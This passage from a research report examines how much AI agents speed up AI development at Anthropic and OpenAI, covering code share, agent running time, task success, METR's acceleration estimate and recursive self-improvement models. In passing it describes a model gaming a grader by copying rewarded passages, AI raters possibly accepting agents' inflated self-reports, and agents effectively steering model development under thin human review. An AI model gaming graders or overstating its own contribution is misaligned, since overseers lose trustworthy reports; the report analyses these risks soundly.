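Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. But the 80% figure leaves out the throwaway scripts that researchers write for their experiments, so it describes engineering better than research.

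In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The daily number was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a line count measures quantity rather than quality.

The two figures together suggest that most of Claude's code is additional, because engineers still merge roughly as much code not written by Claude as they did in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of a typical engineer's lines, the other 20% would be 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times everything that engineer merged in 2024. If it wrote 90%, the rest would be 0.8 times the 2024 amount.

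Some of the additional code is valuable. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites them as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so they increased Claude's share of the code without replacing anyone's work. They also made the software more reliable, but that doesn't necessarily make the next model better.

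For these reasons, the share of code that AI writes can rise much faster than productivity. In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Counting only merged code should exclude some of this, since each change has to pass a review, but at Anthropic Claude does part of the reviewing by automatically reading every proposed change. The company found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which makes it a useful extra check but a poor substitute for human reviewers.

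Sundar Pichai gave a similar figure for Google in October 2024, saying that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Coding agents were not yet common, so the share is probably much higher now. The figure also covers the whole company, including products such as Search and Maps, so it is weak evidence of how much of Gemini's development AI does.

### Whether the agent finished the job

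Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code does what an employee asked. It divides sessions into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. Another Claude counts a session as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded on 76% of these in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

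Success is hardest to judge on these tasks. An engineer who doesn't know what the right answer looks like may accept a plausible wrong one. The session would then contain no correction, and the judge could count it as a success. Anthropic notes that changes in what employees ask for can also move the success rate. Those changes would have to be very large to explain a rise of 50 points, so Claude has almost certainly improved, but the 76% figure is much less certain.

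### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company built the index by examining internal records of its work, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic's own models then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

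The earlier claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the work comes from the index. That was the share at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives 1% for March, which fits the same trend. None of the work was at AL5 and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where people still direct the agent closely.

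The share at AL4 can rise without people handing over any of their existing work, so the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months isn't necessarily a rapid handover. Suppose a team does 74 tasks a month, and agents then start doing 26 small clean-up jobs that nobody had time for. The share at AL4 goes from zero to 26%, although people still do the same 74 tasks. Anthropic's 800 API fixes show that agents do take on such jobs.

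Work records can also overstate the agents' share. Agents leave a written trace of nearly everything they do, but an index based on documents will tend to miss human contributions such as talking a colleague out of a bad experiment over lunch.

The ratings may also be biased because Claude rates work that Claude helped to do. It might accept without question an agent's confident report of its own contribution, which would push the ratings up. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the same model rated every month in the same way, the bias would distort the level of the ratings more than the trend. People outside the company could test for bias by rating a sample of the same records without knowing Claude's ratings.

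Anthropic says it will publish these measures regularly. On 5 November, its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised another report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of AI progress inside the company, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The September post also says that at any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If that number held around the clock, the agents worked the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

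### Running time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI reports its agents' running time in "agent-workdays" of eight hours each. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total workdays were fewer than the staff's.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about OpenAI's November update, reports that agent use at the company had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

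An agent-workday measures how long the software ran, not how much it achieved. An agent that spends eight hours restarting a job that keeps crashing adds a full agent-workday and produces nothing. The Claude agent that found the fault in Anthropic's training jobs did days of human work in about a quarter of an agent-workday. So a ratio of 3.1 doesn't mean that agents did three times as much work as people.

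OpenAI also calculates what each researcher's use of agents would cost at the prices it charges customers. The median was more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, while the 90th percentile rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives September figures of $1,500 for the median and $11,000 for the 90th percentile, so the 90th-percentile figure more than doubled in a month.

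These figures are based on list prices, not OpenAI's actual costs, and a switch to a more expensive model would raise them even if the agents did no more work. They still show that a tenth of researchers use agents at least nine times as much as the median researcher, so a few heavy users could account for much of the growth in total running time. "Researcher" here means everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

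The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that "output for the typical research employee" has risen 124-fold since December. In context, "output" appears to mean the amount of text that agents generate for that employee, and it can't mean the amount of research the employee produces.

Other records give better evidence of whether the agents are useful. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not account for all of the increase. Changes in how staff get help are more convincing. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but OpenAI says that attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. Posts asking for help in a main support channel have also declined, apparently without moving to another channel run by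 people. Researchers would probably have gone back to their colleagues if the agents' help had been poor.

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to sort its agents' text output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and monitoring of training runs have also increased. High-level planning remains "a minimal fraction" of the text.

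This measure understates planning because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. An agent could recommend the next big training run in one paragraph, then write thousands of lines of code to prepare it. The small share shows that agents spend little of their effort on planning, but their advice could still greatly affect a lab's plans.

### Which tasks OpenAI's agents complete

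OpenAI's data on task success come closer to measuring output. An AI classifier examines the tasks researchers give to agents, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. The September report covered January to July and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose over that period, though most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help.

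The November update estimates how often agents succeed by themselves. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents still failed or needed help on almost two-thirds of the longer tasks, a month after OpenAI said it had its research intern.

Success also varied greatly by type of work.

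| Type of work | Tasks agents completed by themselves |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Agents can thus write most of a lab's code and still fail at most coding tasks of certain kinds. If an engineer repairs a failed attempt and keeps nine-tenths of its lines, the agent gets credit for 90% of the code even though its attempt counts as a failure. TechRadar reports that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A classifier could miss these mistakes.

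OpenAI warns that the overall success rate also depends on which tasks people delegate. Suppose half of a team's requests are to monitor training runs and half are to write serving code. At the rates in the table, the team's agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grew to four-fifths of the requests, the rate would rise to about 68% without any improvement in the agents. The rate can also fall without the agents getting worse, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks. Separating tasks by length removes only part of this problem.

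Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, creates a further bias. Researchers can usually tell within hours whether a script runs, but they may need months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. The success rate is therefore more informative about tasks whose outcomes are known quickly.

Anthropic's 76% for Claude and OpenAI's 35% can't be compared directly. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI groups them by how long they take. The companies also use different judges and definitions of success.

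### A week in an invented research team

All of these measures can be high while people still make every important decision. For example, a team of five researchers might want to improve their lab's next model. On Monday, the team leader considers three proposals and decides to find out why the current model loses track of long documents, so the other two proposals get no chips.

Ten agents then work around the clock through Friday. They write the experiment code, train dozens of small models and fix the runs that crash. By Wednesday, they have two promising training recipes, and they recommend the one with the higher score. A researcher reads a sample of answers from that recipe's model and notices that it has learned to copy out long passages, which the grader rewards. She chooses the other recipe. On Friday, the agents report that its gains hold at three model sizes, and the leader approves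 it for the next model.

The week's records would look like this:

- **Running time:** The agents ran for 1,200 hours, or 150 agent-workdays. The five people worked 25 days, so the ratio is 6 to 1.
- **Spending:** The agents used $60,000 of inference, or $2,400 per person per day.
- **Code:** The team merged 20,000 lines, of which agents wrote 18,000, or 90%.
- **Automation:** The records list 40 tasks. Twelve were at AL4 (30%) and 25 at AL3, which puts 92.5% at AL3 or above. None was at AL5.
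- **Success:** The agents completed nine of the 12 AL4 tasks without correction, or 75%.

The other three tasks were choosing the problem, choosing the recipe and giving final approval. People did these with no help beyond the agents' reports, so the tasks count as AL0. Together they took about three of the team's 200 working hours. If the leader had picked a worthless problem on Monday, the agents could still have run as long, written as much code and completed as many tasks, and you couldn't tell from the figures that the week had been wasted.

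The index would also change little if people had stopped making the decisions. Suppose the leader had let the agents choose the problem and the recipe, and had approved everything after a quick look. The three tasks would move from AL0 to AL4, and the share at AL4 would rise only from 30% to 37.5%, but agents would in effect be deciding what went into the next model. To distinguish the two weeks, a lab would have to record who proposed each option and how often people overruled the agents.

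For the November update, OpenAI asked specialists where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. They said the ideas still came mostly from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of the main ideas, although models had helped to carry them out. The division was less clear in pretraining, where specialists had developed some solutions with Codex and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

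People may take too much credit for their ideas, especially those they came up with during a long exchange with an agent. But the specialists' answers fit the low share of planning in the agents' text and the poor research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found. OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI at choosing research directions. One pretraining specialist agreed that he or she was better at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

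## Has AI made AI development faster?

The amount of code written, agent hours and completed tasks measure how much work a lab gets done, not how fast its models improve. To measure that, researchers can check whether the models' test scores now rise as much in six months as they used to in a year. Even if they do, AI may not be the cause, because the lab may have bought more chips, hired more people or found a better way to train its models.

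Suppose a lab merges three times as much code as last year, has three times as many chips, and improves its models twice as fast. To work out how much of that speedup came from AI, someone has to estimate how fast the lab would have improved its models with the same chips, staff and money but no help from AI. Nobody can observe that directly, so the estimate always involves some judgement. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, has tried to estimate this for Anthropic.

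### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

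*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, gains in algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents and internal staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. METR reached its own conclusions but depended on Anthropic for nearly everything it examined.

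Readers of the public version depend on METR in turn. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they relied on evidence that had been removed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

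### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve of this kind:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Fitting all the scores together gives every model a value of *C* on the same scale, even models that were never tested on the same benchmark. When models reach the top score on an old benchmark, their scores on harder benchmarks can still differ.

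METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this scale before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall conclusion is less precise than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. All of these estimates show some acceleration, but the lowest show hardly any.

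Much of the evidence for acceleration depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it added newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. thezvi points out that with public models alone, you could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

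The index also covers mainly tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it could exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. It can also understate the improvement. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of progress, although Anthropic described it as a noticeable improvement for internal use. He guesses that Anthropic hadn't bothered to give an internal model a wide range of general skills. If so, a model can become considerably more useful to the lab's researchers with little change in its score.

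### What else could have sped Anthropic up?

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd listed several ways to explain Mythos Preview's unusually high score in the spring without AI doing research. The jump was a single data point. Anthropic had also lagged behind on the index and might just have caught up. Or it might have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. A jump in size would bring forward progress that Anthropic would otherwise have made later, but the company couldn't keep making such jumps.

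METR had data on three more models than Todd did, which makes it harder to dismiss the change as one lucky result. Unlike Todd, it could also look at how much computing power Anthropic had used for training. Labs have increased training compute for years, and steady growth can explain steady progress, but it would have had to speed up to explain a faster pace. METR is "confident" that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But that finding doesn't cover chips used for experiments, and having more of those could also help a lab improve its models faster.

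METR can't so easily rule out that Anthropic was catching up with other developers. One reason it gives for why it may have overestimated the acceleration is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make the 1.9 figure too high, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

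New techniques can also speed up progress, and one recently did. Epoch AI tested several measures of AI capability for acceleration. Three were best explained by a separate, faster trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. At about the same time, developers had begun using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, which by itself could account for the change. So faster improvement on these measures isn't evidence that AI has been doing the research.

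METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. For October 2026, it attributes most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR calls it uncertain. METR had thought any large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder and progress depends heavily on compute, so some other input would have to grow enormously to compensate. The amount of work done by agents has grown enormously, and the staff METR interviewed said it was speeding them up. The timing is consistent with AI causing the acceleration, but much of the evidence that would show a causal link is missing from the public version.

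The staff also told METR that AI mostly assists them. According to CNA, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, but saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic can therefore work about twice as fast while people remain involved in every important step. In terms of the RSI definitions discussed earlier, this is the best public evidence so far that models are measurably speeding up the development of their successors, though it is not evidence that they can develop them alone.

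Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Why the public frontier hasn't bent

On Epoch's own index, however, the frontier (the highest score any developer has reached by a given date) has risen at a steady rate since 2024. If AI had doubled the pace of progress everywhere during the past year, you would expect the frontier to have risen faster in that year than before.

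Both results can be right. Anthropic could double its own pace by catching up with the leader, and the frontier would rise no faster until Anthropic pulled ahead. The public frontier also leaves out models that a lab keeps for itself, and Models 3 and 4 finished training only in the autumn. There is also little reason to assume that all labs have sped up equally. Google DeepMind's managers and specialists reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of their research.

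The frontier's steady rise is evidence against the strongest reading of METR's result, that the whole field now moves twice as fast as before. This trend will be more informative once models as capable as Model 4 are public. If the frontier still rises at the old rate after that, catching up will seem a more likely explanation of Anthropic's 1.9 than it does now.

### Has Anthropic passed its own twofold mark?

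Anthropic considers acceleration serious if AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In August 2026, its public risk report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident of this than before, because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 didn't say the threshold had been reached either. It estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

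METR's estimate of 1.9 is compatible with this because it measures the whole acceleration, whatever caused it. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration on a logarithmic scale, AI made progress 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67, times as fast, and everything else made it about 1.14 times as fast. For AI alone to have doubled the pace with the same share, the whole acceleration would have to be about 2.4 times, which is still inside METR's confidence interval.

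The result also depends on the starting point. METR compares Anthropic's present pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when the staff already had chatbots and early coding agents. Benzinga describes Anthropic's August estimate as a comparison with research done without AI. If AI was already making the company 1.2 times as fast during METR's earlier period, its total effect would be 1.67 × 1.2, or almost exactly two. Nobody can check the 1.2 figure, and a slightly higher or lower one would put Anthropic above or below its mark of two.

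So the estimates don't conflict outright, but METR disputes how Anthropic presented its own. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the August report with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

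In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted by thezvi. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she thinks the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has been crossed.

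Cotra may be right, but the published numbers can't prove it. They are consistent with a speedup from AI of slightly less than 2x or well over 2x, and one year of faster progress is weak evidence that the speedup is sustained. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible best guess in August, though it sounded much more certain than Anthropic's private view.

### What staff think AI does for them

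Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was probably somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases, but it still finds the overall claim plausible.

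The poll's question is harder to answer than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward meaning of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. The article calls a gain of that size very unlikely. An engineer who finishes a script in a quarter of the usual time might easily answer "four" without meaning this.

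By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

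METR's distrust goes back to an experiment in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers completed 245 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of 4.9 years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or prohibit AI tools. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster. But it had slowed them down by 19%, according to *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025).

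Those tools are now out of date, so the 19% figure is not a guide to how much Claude helps Anthropic today. METR warned at the time that the result might not hold for smaller projects or less experienced developers, and that it could change quickly. The finding about perception may still hold, though. Developers who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped at all, so it would be unwise to rely on today's developers to tell a fourfold gain from a twofold one.

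METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers now refuse to work without AI, even for a study. Those who use agents also work so differently that timing a single task is less informative. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR’s developer productivity research* that METR believes the gains are growing but can no longer measure them reliably this way. If the developers who gain most are also the most likely to refuse, a trial of the remaining developers will underestimate the benefit.

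METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These are still people's own estimates, with the same weaknesses. But the gap between the two answers makes sense, because when AI makes a task faster, people do more of the tasks that weren't worth their time before. Someone might build a dashboard in a tenth of the time, for example, but add little to what the company achieves because few colleagues will use it.

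### Extra code and finished work

The gap is wider for code. Merged code per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold since 2024, yet METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The periods don't match exactly, but progress would have sped up far more if research depended only on code and each extra line had contributed as much as the earlier ones.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.

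A simple calculation shows how so much code can yield a much smaller gain. Suppose a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else as follows:

output = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

If *a* is one-third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). Output grows less than code because it also depends on the remaining tasks, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If only half of the additional code is worth having, the researcher effectively has 4.5 times as much code, and output rises to 1.65 times its original level.

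Kwa's assumption about quality is the weak point, because agents often write longer code than a person would, and some of the extra code may have very little value. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments also need chips.

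Code output has also grown far beyond Anthropic. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded roughly one billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025. According to Anthropic, it was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. A commit can be a whole program or one corrected character, so the count is a poor measure of how much more useful software people are finishing.

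Somebody also has to review the changes, make them work together and deploy them. Bowley accepts the evidence that AI speeds up the writing of code. But he points out that METR's trials followed individual open-source developers on single tasks, which is a narrow view of how software gets delivered. A team that shares a large codebase has to coordinate its changes, and writing code faster does little to help with that. Review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the wait for approval offsets some of the time engineers save on writing code.

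## Would each successor speed up the making of the next?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about 1.9 times as fast as before, but progress will keep speeding up only if each new model raises the pace again. I. J. Good thought this would "unquestionably" happen once machines could design better machines. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when AI does all the research, progress can slow down if discoveries get harder to make or some other input runs short.

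### While people still do part of the work

Amdahl's law, introduced earlier, shows how far a lab can get with partial automation. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work and does it ten times as fast. The lab then works this many times as fast:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

If AI agents cut their part of the work from 80 of every 100 hours to eight, and people still need 20 hours for the rest, the work goes about 3.6 times as fast overall. Agents that did their part 100 times as fast would raise the overall speedup only to 4.8, and no agent could raise it above five.

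If AI took over half of the remaining work, that ceiling would double. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of AI research, where better technology gets more research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A 1% improvement in technology shrinks that share by *μ*%. To halve the share, technology has to become twice as good if *μ* is 1, and four times as good if *μ* is 0.5.

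In the model, a lab can also move its staff to wherever they add most. People whose tasks AI has taken over can help with the tasks it can't do, which raises the ceiling further if those tasks can be shared out. More engineers can review code faster, but five times as many team leaders won't choose a research direction five times as fast.

### Once AI does all the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a system that handles all of AI development, from research questions to finished models. The amount of research then depends on software efficiency, or how much a lab gets out of a given amount of computing power. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Davidson told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers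 drive the biggest innovations today. A lab could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI as good as those researchers.

More researchers won't speed up progress if each discovery takes much more work than the last. The returns to research, *r*, measure how these two effects compare. As Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, if doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2*ʳ*, the returns are *r*. In a simple version of the model, efficiency *A* depends on all the research effort so far, *R*:

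*A* ∝ *Rʳ*

To double *A*, the lab has to multiply its total effort by 2^(1/*r*). But after each doubling it has twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

With *r* = 2, each doubling needs about 1.41 times as much effort as the previous one, but twice as many researchers are doing the work, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling took six months, the next four would take about 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 and 1.5 months, and efficiency in the equation would become infinite after about 20 months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone in the field literally expects this. Something will stop the process earlier, though efficiency might rise by many orders of magnitude first.

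With *r* = 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much effort as the one before. With only twice as many researchers, it takes 1.35 times as long as the previous doubling. Five doublings take almost five years, compared with 17 months when *r* = 2. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months and progress is exponential but doesn't accelerate.

Many of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

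d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is *r*, so if labour grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate of *A* keeps rising when λ is larger than β. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the extra researchers more than offset the added difficulty.

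The model includes only additional copies of the same researcher. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion" and suggests treating it as a lower bound, because a lab could also make its AI researchers more intelligent. But the model leaves out anything besides labour that might slow research, so the actual speed-up could fall below that bound.

### Estimates of r

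If progress has been fairly steady, researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year. This gives *r* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown.

They also list other estimates of how fast efficiency has grown. The table shows the *r* that each would imply if research effort tripled every year.

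| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5x | 0.37 | 3.3 times |
| Pretraining, frontier-size models | 2.5x | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3x | 1.0 | The same |
| All of model development, lower estimate | 3.5x | 1.14 | 0.92 times |
| All of model development, higher estimate | 10x | 2.1 | 0.70 times |

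These values are consistent with both a rapid runaway and a loop that soon fades. The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Staff numbers at frontier labs have grown two- to threefold a year. If total effort had only doubled, a tripling of efficiency would give an *r* of about 1.6. But effort may recently have grown much more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower *r* unless progress sped up to match.

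*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a post on the blog Noahpinion, describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and show that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last. This makes a runaway less likely but doesn't rule it out, because it shows only that β is above zero, not that β is larger than λ. All of these estimates also rely on periods when people did most of the research and computing power was growing, so they may be a poor guide to a lab where AI does the research on a fixed supply of chips.

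### Experiments need chips

The main objection to the feedback model is that research also needs experiments. Agents can write a million proposals overnight, but if the lab has chips for only a hundred experiments, most will go untested. The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose ideas more carefully and design small tests that predict results at full size.

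Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power by estimating the elasticity of substitution between them, σ. If σ is above 1, more AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, and the loop can run away if the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, the chips limit useful research effort however many agents the lab runs. A runaway would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a fixed human staff alone could cause an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

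They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the labs used far more of it per employee. If research simply combines labour with computing power, the labs' behaviour implies a σ of 2.58, meaning one can easily replace the other.

But frontier models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, based on how many near-frontier experiments a lab could run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in their theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

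So the same data support opposite conclusions about the objection, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is correct. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their staff numbers include people who don't do research, and they had to estimate many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements. Based on one report about OpenAI, they also assumed that every lab used a third as much computing power for research as for training every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, which could make the −0.10 estimate badly wrong.

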